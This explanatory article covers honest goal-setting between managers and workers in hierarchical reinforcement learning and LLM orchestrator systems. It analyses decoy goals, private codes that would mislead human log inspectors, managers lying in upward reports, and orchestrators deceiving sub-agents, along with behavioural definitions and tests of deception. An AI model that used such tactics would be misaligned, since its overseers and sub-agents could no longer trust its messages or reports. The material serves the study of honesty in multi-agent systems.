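# Honest goal-setting between managers and workers in hierarchical multi-agent learning

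## Managers, workers and goals in hierarchical learning

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that divides a task between levels of decision-making. A higher-level agent, the manager, chooses goals, and a lower-level agent, the worker, acts to reach them. Hierarchies with more than two levels also have middle managers, which take goals from the level above and set goals for the level below. A manager sets a goal by sending a goal message, a command in whatever code the system uses that specifies what the worker should achieve.

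Managers learn from rewards just as workers do, and a manager's reward usually depends on what its workers get done. So a manager may earn more by sending a goal for its side effects, or by passing word upwards that a worker succeeded when it failed. Whether lying pays better than telling the truth turns largely on the payment rule that the designer picks. ("Pay" is the economists' word. In a learning system it means the number that training pushes the agent to increase.)

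### Terms from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The true reward is the score for the task the designer wants done, but many agents in a hierarchy learn from a different reward.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: it gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

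G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates its effect with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 1, every route that reaches the reward has the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer a shorter one. If γ is 0.9 instead, each step of delay reduces the remaining return by a tenth, so the shortest route has the highest return.

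The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. The difference between the two is the advantage:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If a state has value 5 and an action there has a Q of 7, the action's advantage is 2, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage averages zero over the policy's own choices. Feudal systems have often used Q-learning, which stores an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

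When several agents learn at once, they are in a game. Each has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, therefore defines an agent's value relative to the joint policy, which is the combination of all the agents' policies. Murphy explains that, as a result, the other agents are part of any one learner's environment, so that environment keeps changing as they learn. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. It need not be good for any of them. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Murphy uses, both players get −3 at the only equilibrium, although both could have got −1.

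### The feudal scheme of 1992

The standard reference for managers and workers in this sense is *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Dayan and Hinton wanted to speed up Q-learning by running it at several scales of space and time at once, and they modeled control on a feudal fiefdom. A manager has absolute power over the managers beneath it and must satisfy the one above or be punished.

Their example is a maze on a square grid. Level 0 is the whole maze, with a single manager. Level 1 divides the maze into quarters, each with its own manager, and each further level divides every region into quarters again, down to single squares. The five commands are to move North, South, East or West into the neighbouring region, or to search for the goal inside the current one. The action at the top level is always to search, because the whole maze has no neighbour. At the bottom level only the four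 moves are available, because an agent cannot search inside a single square.

Suppose the agent is in one quarter of the maze and the level-0 manager orders it South. The manager of that quarter has a table of Q estimates, indexed by the order from above and the agent's position on the next finer grid. These estimate the length of the path to either of the two smaller regions just across the southern border. The manager picks a command for the level below at random, favouring commands with better estimates. That command becomes part of the state of the next manager down, which chooses in the same way, and this continues down the hierarchy until the agent takes one step on the grid. A manager regains control only when the agent has entered a different region at that manager's scale.

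No worker has to understand its commands beforehand. Each maximises its reward given the current command, so what "South" means to a trained worker is simply the difference the command makes to its choices. (It follows that if a manager sent "South" and consistently rewarded going East, "South" would come to mean East.)

One of Dayan and Hinton's two central principles is reward hiding, which means that a worker is rewarded for meeting the goal its manager set, whether or not this serves the larger task. The worker earns its reward even if the goal was a mistake, and gets nothing for missing the goal, even if its blunder happens to give the manager what it needed. This helps early in training, because workers can become good at carrying out small orders long before the system first finds the goal of the maze. The drawback is that a worker's reward does not depend on whether its orders are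 sensible.

Information hiding runs in both directions. A worker does not know its manager's task, and the manager's own superior does not know how the manager chose to carry out its orders. Each manager sees the world only at the level of detail of its own commands. It does need to know whether a worker has completed the task and roughly what the attempt cost. In the maze, it doesn't rely on anyone's report for either fact, and it can see for itself whether the agent has crossed a border.

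Under the last rule, a manager updates its estimates after a move only if the resulting transition matches the orders given at every lower level. Managers should learn, in the paper's words, only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". Suppose a manager orders East, but the worker goes North and the agent happens to reach the goal. If the manager learned from this, it would raise its estimate for East, which had nothing to do with the success. The rule keeps such errors out of the table, but it also discards experience. "Honest" here means obedient and describes workers, and the 1992 scheme has no matching requirement for managers.

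### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary one-step Q-learning in a 32×32 maze. Over about 500 learning iterations, they tracked the number of steps the agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over all testing locations.

At first the feudal system did worse than Q-learning. Many low-level moves were wasted because they did not carry out the higher-level order, and the system had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong regions. After a while it overtook Q-learning and reached the goal much faster. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to the way it explores. Once a high-level manager chooses a distant part of the maze, it can send the agent straight there without searching the area in between. The same pattern appeared when they moved the goal. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but it had already learned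 how to get around the maze.

They add that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the curves with care. They also don't report the spread between training runs, so the size of the gap is weak evidence. The pattern of slow learning followed by fast learning is better supported, because they offer an explanation for it and also tested mazes of other sizes. Those tests suggested that the advantage appears after fewer iterations as the task gets harder.

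Some of the hierarchy's drawbacks are built into its design. At one square the trained system prefers North where South would be better, only because of where the region borders fall. Every worker must learn to obey every command, including useless ones. A worker that knew its manager's own orders could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager, but giving every worker that knowledge would defeat the purpose of the hierarchy. Dayan and Hinton worry most about a manager's coarse view, because what happens next can depend on details the manager does not see, which can make its problem insoluble.

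### Later feudal systems

Later work has mostly kept this division of rewards. In *FeUdal Networks*, the 2017 version for deep neural networks, the manager learns from the task's reward and sends the worker a vector giving the direction in which to change the state (*Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025). *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Khehra and Cini, 2023) likewise gives the environment's reward to a single top manager and rewards all those below it according to the goals they receive. The paper also cites Ahilan and Dayan's 2019 extension of the feudal idea to several agents.

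Some systems, however, relax reward hiding. Marzi and colleagues note that lower levels can instead maximise a mix of goal reward and environment reward. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards each worker with the advantage of the sub-manager that sent it the goal, so the worker's reward depends on how good the goal was for the level above.

When both levels are learning, a failure can mean either that the manager chose a poor goal or that the worker failed to execute a good one, and the outcome alone does not show which. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem across levels. The obedience rule of 1992 is a crude answer to this problem.

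It was also unclear for a long time whether two such learners would converge, since each changes the problem the other is learning to solve. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that they do for one two-level version of feudal Q-learning, in which the manager learns from the task's reward and the worker learns from whatever reward the designer chooses. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the states, actions and goals are finite in number, that both levels keep exploring, and that the manager's learning steps shrink relative to the worker's. The last condition gives the worker time to adapt to the manager's current behaviour before that behaviour changes much.

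Manenti and Iannelli interpret the end point of learning as the equilibrium of a two-player game in which the manager leads and the worker follows. In a small grid test, their system matched the total reward of ordinary Q-learning, and it learned faster when the worker's reward included some of the task reward. The theorem covers tables of estimates, not neural networks. An equilibrium means only that neither side gains by changing alone, so it doesn't establish whether the manager's goals are truthful.

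### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Systems of language models now use the same arrangement under other names. An orchestrator (the manager) breaks a job into parts, hands them to sub-agents (the workers), and combines their results. The arrangement is common, but there is little evidence about how it is trained. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys how developers train such teams. The survey's clearest public case of a trained orchestrator is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose reward combines performance with bonuses for parallel work and for finishing. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, Zhang found public descriptions of how parallel agents or sub-agents work, but no disclosure that their coordination is trained with reinforcement learning.

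Zhang lists seven differences from classical multi-agent learning, and two of them matter most for goal-setting. The first is that messages are free text. A maze manager has five commands, each with an exact test of success. An instruction such as "find out why the payment page fails" has no such test, so somebody has to judge whether the sub-agent has done it. The sub-agent also understands words from earlier training, not only from what this manager has rewarded, so an orchestrator can mislead it in a way that a maze manager could not mislead an untrained worker. The second difference is that how much information stays hidden depends on what the orchestrator chooses to write.

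The number of workers can also vary. Dayan and Hinton allowed only one possible worker at each level at any time, so the manager chose only the task. An orchestrator may also decide how many sub-agents to create, and Moonshot reports up to 100 for Kimi K2.5. This makes blame harder to assign. Zhang argues that records of what happened after an orchestrator created a sub-agent cannot be used to determine what would have happened without it, unless training also includes comparable points where the orchestrator did not create one or the analyst makes further assumptions.

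### Three ways to pay a manager

A designer can pay a manager in at least three ways:

- Outcome pay gives the manager the true reward.
- Attainment pay gives the manager a reward when workers reach the goals it set, whatever those goals are worth.
- Learning-progress pay gives the manager the improvement in a worker's success rate.

All three concern the manager's income. Reward hiding concerns the worker's, and a designer can combine it with any of them.

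Suppose a manager has one worker and can send it one of two goals. Goal A is worth 10 in true reward, and the worker reaches it 30% of the time. Goal B is worth 2, and the worker reaches it 90% of the time. A missed goal is worth nothing. These are the worker's current success rates. Practice might raise either one, and the example leaves open how quickly.

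## What it means for a goal message to be honest

Suppose the manager in this example orders goal B, although a success at A is worth five times as much. The message isn't false, because "Reach goal B" is a command, and commands are neither true nor false. According to the handbook entry *Speech act theory*, the Stoics already held that only judgements are true or false, and set them apart from questions, imperatives and wishes. So we can't define an honest goal message simply as a true one.

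In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle explains the difference with two identical lists, an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. If both lists say bacon but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list by changing the word. The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because his list was supposed to guide what he bought. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. The detective has to make his words match the world, while the shopper has to make the world match the words. A goal message works like the shopping list, and an upward report works like the detective's.

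An order can still be insincere. On Searle's account, giving an order expresses a desire that the hearer carry it out, whether or not the speaker has that desire. The desire is the order's sincerity condition, just as belief is a statement's.

### Orders that carry information

A manager often sees something its worker can't, so its orders also carry information. The standard model of this is David Lewis's signalling game, introduced in *Convention* (1969). A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both get a payoff if the act suits the state. With two states, two signals and two acts, two codes work perfectly. They differ only in which signal stands for which state, and nothing in the game makes either one correct.

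Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, treats meaning as a property that signals have once the players have settled into a code. The players may never settle into one. Skyrms, in *Signals*, describes pooling equilibria, in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. Signals in these equilibria mean nothing, even though neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

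In a working code, each signal goes with both a state and an act, so "red" could mean "the target is red" or "go to red". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such meanings as apparent hybrids of assertion and directive. Lewis separated the two by who has to deliberate. A signal is directive if the sender works out what to do and the receiver just does it, and assertive if the sender passes on what it saw and the receiver works out what to do. Huttegger built this into a game in which each player chooses whether to deliberate, and gives the example of a doctor who tells patients what to do rather than what is wrong with them.

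Chen (2025) reports two objections in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*. Franke argued that linguists don't identify imperatives by checking who deliberated. Zollman pointed out that signals in Huttegger's game still reveal both the state and the act completely, whereas an imperative should settle the act without revealing the state. Zollman's criterion suits feudal managers. When a manager sends "South", the worker knows exactly what to do but never learns which of many possible reasons the manager had for sending it.

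### Sincerity, accuracy and stable meaning

Honesty in a goal message therefore involves the sender's preferences, the sender's information and the code. For example, a manager may be able to see which of several coloured landmarks is the target, while the worker can move but can't see which one it is.

A goal is sincere if the manager's own estimates favour its achievement. One way to test this is to hold the worker's attempt fixed and vary only whether it succeeds:

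V(attempt, goal reached) − V(attempt, goal missed) > 0

Here V is the manager's estimate of its own future return. Side effects of the attempt appear in both terms and cancel, so only the value of reaching the goal remains.

A goal is accurate if it matches what the task requires, given the manager's information. If the manager sees that the target is blue, the accurate goal is the blue landmark. Accuracy is judged by the true reward, regardless of what reward the manager receives. Sincerity alone is not enough, because if the manager is rewarded whenever a worker reaches the goal it set, even a useless goal counts as sincere, though it is inaccurate.

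A message has stable meaning if it picks out the same goal every time the manager sends it. This is a property of the code. Without it, the other two properties are hard even to state, because what the manager asked for is not settled.

An upward report must meet a different standard. "The worker reached the blue landmark" is true or false, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts*, someone who asserts what she does not believe has lied. A manager can set a sincere and accurate goal and then lie about whether the worker met it, or set a bad goal and report the result truthfully.

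### Hard cases

A *mistaken manager* can go wrong in two ways. Its sensor may be faulty and show blue when the target is red. The goal "go to blue" is then both sincere and accurate, because it matches the manager's information. Or the manager may be only half-trained and send "go to blue" even though its sensor shows red, because it expects this to earn reward. That goal is sincere but inaccurate. Neither manager is dishonest in the ordinary sense, although both send the worker to the wrong place.

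A *stretch goal* asks for more than the manager expects. Suppose a worker usually collects eight items and the manager asks for twelve. The goal is sincere if the manager would gain from twelve, because an order expresses what the manager wants, not what the manager expects. Whether the goal is accurate depends on the task. If the task rewards every extra item, twelve is a reasonable request. If the task needs exactly eight, the manager has overstated the requirement, perhaps because workers who aim for twelve reach eight more reliably. The goal may then be insincere too, because the manager gains nothing from the last four items.

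The clearest failure of sincerity is a *decoy goal*. For example, a manager sends a worker to the red landmark because the route crosses a pressure plate that opens a door. Once the door is open, it makes no difference to the manager whether the worker reaches the landmark. The goal is also inaccurate, because the task requires the door to be open but doesn't require a worker at the red landmark. But the decoy may raise the true reward, so an insincere goal isn't always harmful.

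A manager and a worker trained together can share a *private code* in which, for example, "red" always means blue. This works as well for them as any other code, since the meaning is stable and the goals can be sincere and accurate. But whether a message is honest can depend on who receives it, because a replacement worker that knows the usual meaning of "red" would go to the wrong landmark, and a human inspecting the logs would be misled. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of codes that agents develop for themselves, describes cases where agents use words differently in different roles, and suggests that they then have separate codes for particular combinations of agents instead of a common language.

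A manager can also be vague on purpose, for example by sending the order "go to a warm-coloured landmark" when it has observed that the target is red. The order is accurate, because red is a warm colour, and it is sincere if reaching a warm-coloured landmark is worth something to the manager, but it leaves out detail. At the extreme, a manager that sends the same vague order whatever it observes is in a pooling equilibrium, and its message carries no information.

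A *withheld purpose* is different because the order itself may be complete. A manager that says "go to red" without saying why, as managers did in the 1992 scheme, has misstated nothing. The order may still reveal the manager's opinion of the worker, as in *Directives, expressives, and motivation* (2017), which models a supervisor who resorts to directives when she has little trust in the agent's ability. Withholding the purpose becomes deceptive when the manager does it to leave the worker with a false belief.

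### How FeUdal Networks gives goals a meaning

The way a designer trains the manager can give its goals a stable meaning. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a manager and a worker inside one neural network that plays video games. The manager turns the screen image into a vector that represents the current state. It sets a goal as a direction in the space of these vectors, and the worker chooses the moves.

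Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained their whole network at once from the worker's actions, because it is differentiable. Training would then have adjusted the goal vector based on how small changes to it affected the worker's actions, in whatever way raised the reward. They rejected this because the goals would lose any semantic meaning and become internal variables. The vector would not specify a result for the worker to bring about, so there would be no fact about whether the worker had succeeded.

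They trained the manager with a separate rule instead:

∇g_t = A_t · ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

The term s_{t+c} − s_t is the change in the state over the next c steps (ten in the experiments), and the cosine measures how closely that change aligns with the goal direction g_t. A_t is the manager's advantage, here the return minus the manager's estimate of it. The rule turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved if the return was higher than estimated, and away from it if the return was lower. The worker receives the game's own reward plus a bonus for moving in the goal direction, so reward hiding is only partial.

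This rule also works against some decoys. Ordinary trial-and-error learning would reinforce whatever goal the manager sent before a good result, even if the worker did something else. This rule instead shifts the goal towards a description of what the worker did. The 1992 obedience rule would have discarded that experience. The protection is incomplete, because if the worker does go to red and opens the door on the way, the state has moved towards red and the rule reinforces the decoy.

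There is some evidence that the goals acquired stable meanings. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, two learned goals roughly matched the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had picked out by hand. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, Vezhnevets and colleagues held individual goals from the manager's output fixed, each for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it swim up for air. But these are only illustrations. The manager also learns the space in which its directions are defined, so a direction's meaning could shift during training.

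A version trained through the worker's gradients scored much worse. The comparison is limited evidence about the goals' meaning, because this version also dropped the worker's bonus and the researchers measured game scores.

### Whether a trained module can lie

Being part of a single network does not prevent the manager in FeUdal Networks from signalling to another part. *Communication and Representation* (2020) treats Lewis's game as a minimal model of communication in general and applies it to signalling within organisms too. Lying also requires belief and intention, which are harder requirements for the manager to meet.

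Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions of both that refer only to behaviour, which Ward had developed earlier with other colleagues. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. It intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have been content with another policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. A sender then deceives a receiver about a proposition when three conditions hold:

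- The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
- The receiver falsely believes the proposition.
- The sender does not believe it.

Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. At equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat, so a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. When the signaller is weak, the opponent still acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, so the opponent has a false belief. A weak signaller would retreat if the opponent were never going to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack,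 and by these definitions it deceives the opponent.

A simpler definition could drop both conditions on the sender and count as deceptive any message that leads the receiver to act on a falsehood. It would be easier to check, but it would not distinguish a manager with a broken sensor from one that lies. Both intend to influence the worker's decision, so only the condition on the sender's belief can separate them, because the manager with the broken sensor believes the falsehood and the lying manager does not. However, a sender that is merely indifferent to the truth also meets the condition of not believing the falsehood. For example, a signaller that always defends acts the same whatever it observes, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

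By these definitions, the decoy goal is insincere, but the manager can't use it to deceive a worker under full reward hiding about what the task needs. That worker earns its reward for reaching red whether or not the task needs anyone there. It would go to red either way, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about what the task needs. But a language-model sub-agent can be deceived if it would act differently knowing the real purpose.

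So a trained module can deceive in this behavioural sense whether or not it has experiences. Strictly speaking, it can deceive with an order, but it lies only when it makes a statement, such as in a report to its manager.

Sahbane and colleagues also showed that a program can apply the definition. They checked every possible setting of two small games and replaced deceptive policies during training, and the sender learned the best honest policy in both. But the games last only one step, and the receiver's policy is fixed. Checking every setting may also be infeasible in larger problems.

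### Measuring honesty in practice

Accuracy is the easiest property to measure when the designer knows the right answer. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained a manager that could see which of 12 landmarks was the target and a worker that could not. The worker's reward depended on its distance from the landmark the manager assigned, while the manager's reward depended on the worker's distance from the target. They recorded how often the manager assigned the correct target. The manager improved only after the worker had learned to follow its messages well, and it eventually assigned the correct target with probability 1. Ahilan and Dayan had fixed in advance which landmark each message stood for, so the meanings were stable.

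A match rate below 1 can result from lying or from random error. In the second game that Sahbane and colleagues used, a sender reports one of three numbers, and in one round out of ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the wrong number. A sender that lies only in those rounds has a match rate of 0.9, and so does a sender that makes random errors in a tenth of rounds. A designer has to check whether the false reports occur in the rounds where the sender gains from them.

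Where nobody fixed the code, a designer can measure how much the messages reveal about the target:

I(M; X) = Σ p(m, x) · log [ p(m, x) / (p(m) · p(x)) ]

The mutual information between the message m and the target x is zero if they are unrelated and grows as the message reveals more about the target. A manager whose private code swaps the red and blue landmarks would have a match rate of zero on those two but high mutual information. A manager that sends messages at random would score low on both measures.

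Informative messages are not enough, because the receiver may ignore them, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines positive signalling as when a sender's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, and positive listening as when messages change the receiver's behaviour. It found that agents can learn positive signalling without positive listening.

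In one experiment, pairs of agents learned to play small games with random payoffs and could exchange messages before acting. An agent's messages correlated with its own next action, with a mutual information of 0.202 in the two-action games. When every message was replaced with a random one before the other agent saw it, so that no message could have any influence, the mutual information was almost the same, at 0.198. The correlation was a by-product of using the same network layers to produce both messages and actions. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

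Lowe and colleagues measured listening directly by changing the message while holding the rest of the situation fixed, then checking how far the receiver's action probabilities moved. The effect was at or very near the minimum in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. They warn against blanking out the messages and watching for a fall in reward, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so reward could fall even if the messages contained nothing useful.

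Under Lowe and colleagues' definition, a receiver shows positive listening if a single message changes its behaviour, which *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls a relatively weak demand. *Emergent Language* uses a looser definition that also counts a receiver that processes a message and then disregards it. For a manager, the useful measure is whether a message changes the worker's behaviour and whether that change brings the worker closer to the goal.

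None of these figures detects a decoy, because a worker can follow an insincere order perfectly. The behavioural definition of intention suggests a test: the experimenter opens the door in advance, changes nothing else, and checks whether the manager still sends the worker to red. If the manager no longer does, getting the door open was the reason for the order.

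## Paying the manager on the final outcome

Under outcome pay, the manager in the example of goals A and B earns most by ordering A. Its expected pay for an order is the worth of the goal times the chance that the worker reaches it:

Goal A: 0.3 × 10 = 3

Goal B: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The manager would be sincere in ordering either goal, because it gets more reward when the worker reaches the goal than when the worker misses. Rewarding the manager on the final outcome also gives it a reason to choose the goal that does more for the task. But if the worker reached A less than 18% of the time, B would have the higher expected value, and the manager would order B until the worker improved.

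### The argument and its premises

The general argument is that a manager that receives the true reward can't gain by misstating what the task requires. It needs six premises:

1. The manager's pay is the true reward.
2. The worker pursues whatever the message names.
3. The worker is competent, meaning that naming a result is the most effective way to get it.
4. Rewarding the worker costs the manager nothing.
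5. The goal vocabulary is adequate, meaning that it has a message for every result the task might call for.
6. Training finds the manager's best policy.

A worker can be competent in this sense and still fail often. A worker that reaches A 30% of the time qualifies if no other order would get it to A more often.

Let J(m) be the expected true reward when the manager sends message m. The manager receives the true reward, and none of it is deducted to reward the worker, so J(m) is also the manager's expected reward. An adequate vocabulary has a message that names the result most worth attempting, given what the manager knows. The worker pursues that result when it receives this message, and no other message would bring the result about more reliably. So no message has a higher J than this honest one, and sending it is optimal for the manager.

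Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible if telling the truth earns at least as much as any lie. The six premises make outcome pay incentive-compatible, but this definition allows ties. A dishonest message earns the same as an honest one if both lead to the same events.

The argument assumes that rewarding the worker doesn't reduce the manager's own reward, which is usually false when one person pays another. Suppose the manager had to pay the worker out of its own reward, and the worker demanded 8 for a success at A and nothing for one at B. Ordering A would then bring the manager 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6, so it would order B instead. Ahilan and Dayan describe their manager's task as a principal-agent problem, the economists' name for getting someone else to act in one's interest. In their system, however, the training program computes the worker's reward without deducting it from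 the manager's. The premise would fail if a designer deducted something from the manager's reward for the workers' time.

### Twelve landmarks

Most of the premises hold by design in Ahilan and Dayan's experiment with landmarks. The manager's reward depends on how close the worker gets to the target, and the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to the landmark the manager named. Both rewards are negative distances, so scores closer to zero are better. The experiment is based on an existing test problem in which both agents received the manager's reward.

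Ahilan and Dayan also helped their system in two ways. Only the worker trained for the first 10 epochs (of 1,000 episodes each), while the untrained manager sent goals more or less at random. Each message stayed in effect for 8 of an episode's 25 steps.

Pretraining helps because an untrained worker makes every goal look poor when goals are judged by results, and the manager may give up on the ones that are hardest to learn. If a novice worker reached A only 10% of the time, A would be worth 1 and B might already be worth more. If the manager then stopped ordering A, the worker would get no practice at it, and A would continue to look poor. Holding each message for several steps addresses another problem, which is that an untrained manager tends to switch goals before the worker can reach any of them.

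Ahilan and Dayan compared the feudal system with two methods that give all agents the same reward. In DDPG, each agent learns separately from its own observations. MADDPG adds a value estimate for each agent that uses every agent's observations and actions during training. For reference, they also scored a policy that ignores the messages and moves to the centre of the landmarks. These are the mean rewards per episode in the last of 100 epochs:

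| Workers | Landmarks | Feudal system | MADDPG | DDPG | Move to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With three landmarks, the feudal system and MADDPG performed almost equally well, and MADDPG converged sooner, after 24 epochs rather than the feudal system's 56. So a shared reward can be enough to produce useful messages when there is little to communicate. With twelve landmarks, MADDPG performed far worse than the feudal system, and DDPG did hardly better than a worker that ignored the messages.

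The agent that sent the messages received the true reward under all three methods, so rewarding it on the final outcome can't explain why their results differed. The methods differed in the worker's reward and in two aids, holding messages and pretraining. Holding messages mattered most. Without it, the feudal system scored about the same as MADDPG, although MADDPG itself gained nothing from holding messages. Pretraining also helped, but the feudal system beat both alternatives without it. The feudal system also had a code from the start, whereas the agents in the other two had to invent one.

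In the twelve-landmark game, the manager eventually reached a match rate of 1, which confirms that rewarding a manager on the final outcome can teach it to name the right target, at least when naming the wrong one can only hurt. That condition holds here because the game has no doors or pressure plates that could make a decoy goal useful.

In a harder version, three workers had to cover three target landmarks out of six without colliding. Ahilan and Dayan made one worker lighter, and so faster, than the others. When they tested the trained system on layouts with two targets nearby and one far away, the manager always sent the fast worker to the far target. The reasoning of the A and B example also applies to several workers, because the value of an order depends on which worker receives it.

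### Why the worker listens

DDPG's result with twelve landmarks resembles a pooling equilibrium, which game theorists also call babbling. A manager and a worker can reach this equilibrium even though both receive the true reward and would gain from a working code.

Learning can get stuck there because each side's incentive depends on the other's behaviour. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) analyses the speaker's side. For communication to evolve, some speakers must lead the listener to more accurate guesses than others do. If the listener guesses at random, its accuracy is the same whoever speaks, so nothing favours the better speaker. *gComm* (2021), which trained listeners to carry out tasks on a small grid, hints at the listener's side. The listeners learned faster with a speaker whose message never changed than with one that sent random messages, which suggests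 that they had learned to ignore the constant message.

Ahilan and Dayan avoid this problem by fixing how each message affects the worker's reward. Even if the manager picks messages at random, the worker gets more reward by going to the named landmark, so it has a reason to obey before the messages contain any information about the target. Once it obeys, different messages send it to different places, and the manager starts to get more reward for good messages than for bad ones. Learning followed this order in the experiment.

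Ahilan and Dayan also illustrate the idea with a simple game. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match, so they need a way to settle who plays which. Player X manages player Y by announcing a goal. If X announces A, Y gets 1 for playing A and 0 for playing B, whatever X does. Y therefore plays A, X's best reply is B, and both get 1. If X announces B, Y plays B and X plays A. X's announcement is sincere because X gains when Y follows it. The announcement works only because it changes Y's payoff, which cheap talk, the subject of a later section, cannot do.

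### Paying workers with the manager's advantage

A fixed mapping requires a designer who knows in advance which results are worth naming. HiMPo, the system in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, does without one. Its goals are lists of numbers with no preset meaning, and the worker's reward contains no term for how well its behaviour matches them. The worker instead receives the advantage of the manager that sent the goal, divided evenly over the steps for which the goal is in force. HiMPo estimates this advantage as

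Adv = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

where r is the task reward that the worker collects under the goal, and the two values are the manager's estimates when it sends the next goal and when it sent this one. The worker earns a positive reward if things turn out better than the manager expected. In the three-level version, each middle manager receives a share of the top manager's advantage plus the task reward of the worker it is directing.

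According to three theorems, one for each level, a level that maximises its own reward also maximises the return on the task. This is because when the advantages are added up along a whole run, the value estimates in the middle cancel, leaving the total return minus the manager's estimate at the start. A worker can't change that first estimate, so it can raise its own total only by raising the return.

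The proofs assume that each level learns while the policies at the other levels stay fixed. The proofs for the two lower levels also require discount factors close to 1 and goals that don't last too long. HiMPo trains all its levels at once so that it needs less experience, and the paper cites earlier work in which this did no harm. The theorems don't cover joint training, which can be unstable for reasons a later section explains.

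HiMPo's reward scheme was tested on a foraging game with ten agents. An agent can eat food for an immediate reward, or carry it to a fixed point, which brings no direct reward but prolongs the episode for everyone. On the hardest map, HiMPo had an average return of 1168 over eight runs. When workers received the task reward on top of the manager's advantage, the average fell to 381, and with the task reward alone it was 375. HiMPo probably did better because the manager's advantage includes its estimate of future reward, so a worker can be rewarded as soon as it delivers food.

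The result doesn't hold everywhere. On the easiest map, workers that received both rewards did best, with a return of 1682 against HiMPo's 1467, although returns varied a lot between runs. In a second test, with robots exploring a grid, the three schemes scored similarly, at 121, 117 and 117 with seven robots. The manager's advantage therefore seems most useful where quick individual rewards draw workers away from a larger gain.

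These experiments measure returns, which are weak evidence about honesty. HiMPo's managers and workers share an interest in the task, but the worker has no separate incentive to follow the manager's goals, so the scheme doesn't rule out babbling. The worker's reward also doesn't give goals the stable meaning that the sincerity test needs. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided this problem by not training FeUdal Networks end to end.

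### Useful messages that are not sincere

The main objection to the argument from outcome pay is that such pay selects for useful messages, which need not be sincere. Suppose a worker covers only 80% of any distance it is told to go. The task requires it to move 10 metres, and the true reward is −(x − 10)², where x is the distance it covers in metres. If the manager says "10", the worker moves 8 metres and the reward is −4. If the manager says "12.5", the worker moves 10 metres and the reward is 0. A manager on outcome pay therefore learns to say "12.5" when its actual goal is 10 metres.

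By the definitions used here, that order is neither accurate nor sincere. The task requires 10 metres, and if the worker covered 12.5, the reward would drop to −6.25, so the manager is better off when the worker falls short of the order. The argument fails here because it assumes a competent worker, and telling this worker to go 10 metres is not the best way to get it to go 10 metres.

More generally, let f(m) be the result the worker produces when it receives message m, and let x* be the best result for the task. Rewarding the manager on the final outcome favours any message for which f(m) = x*. The honest message, x*, is one of these only if f(x*) = x*.

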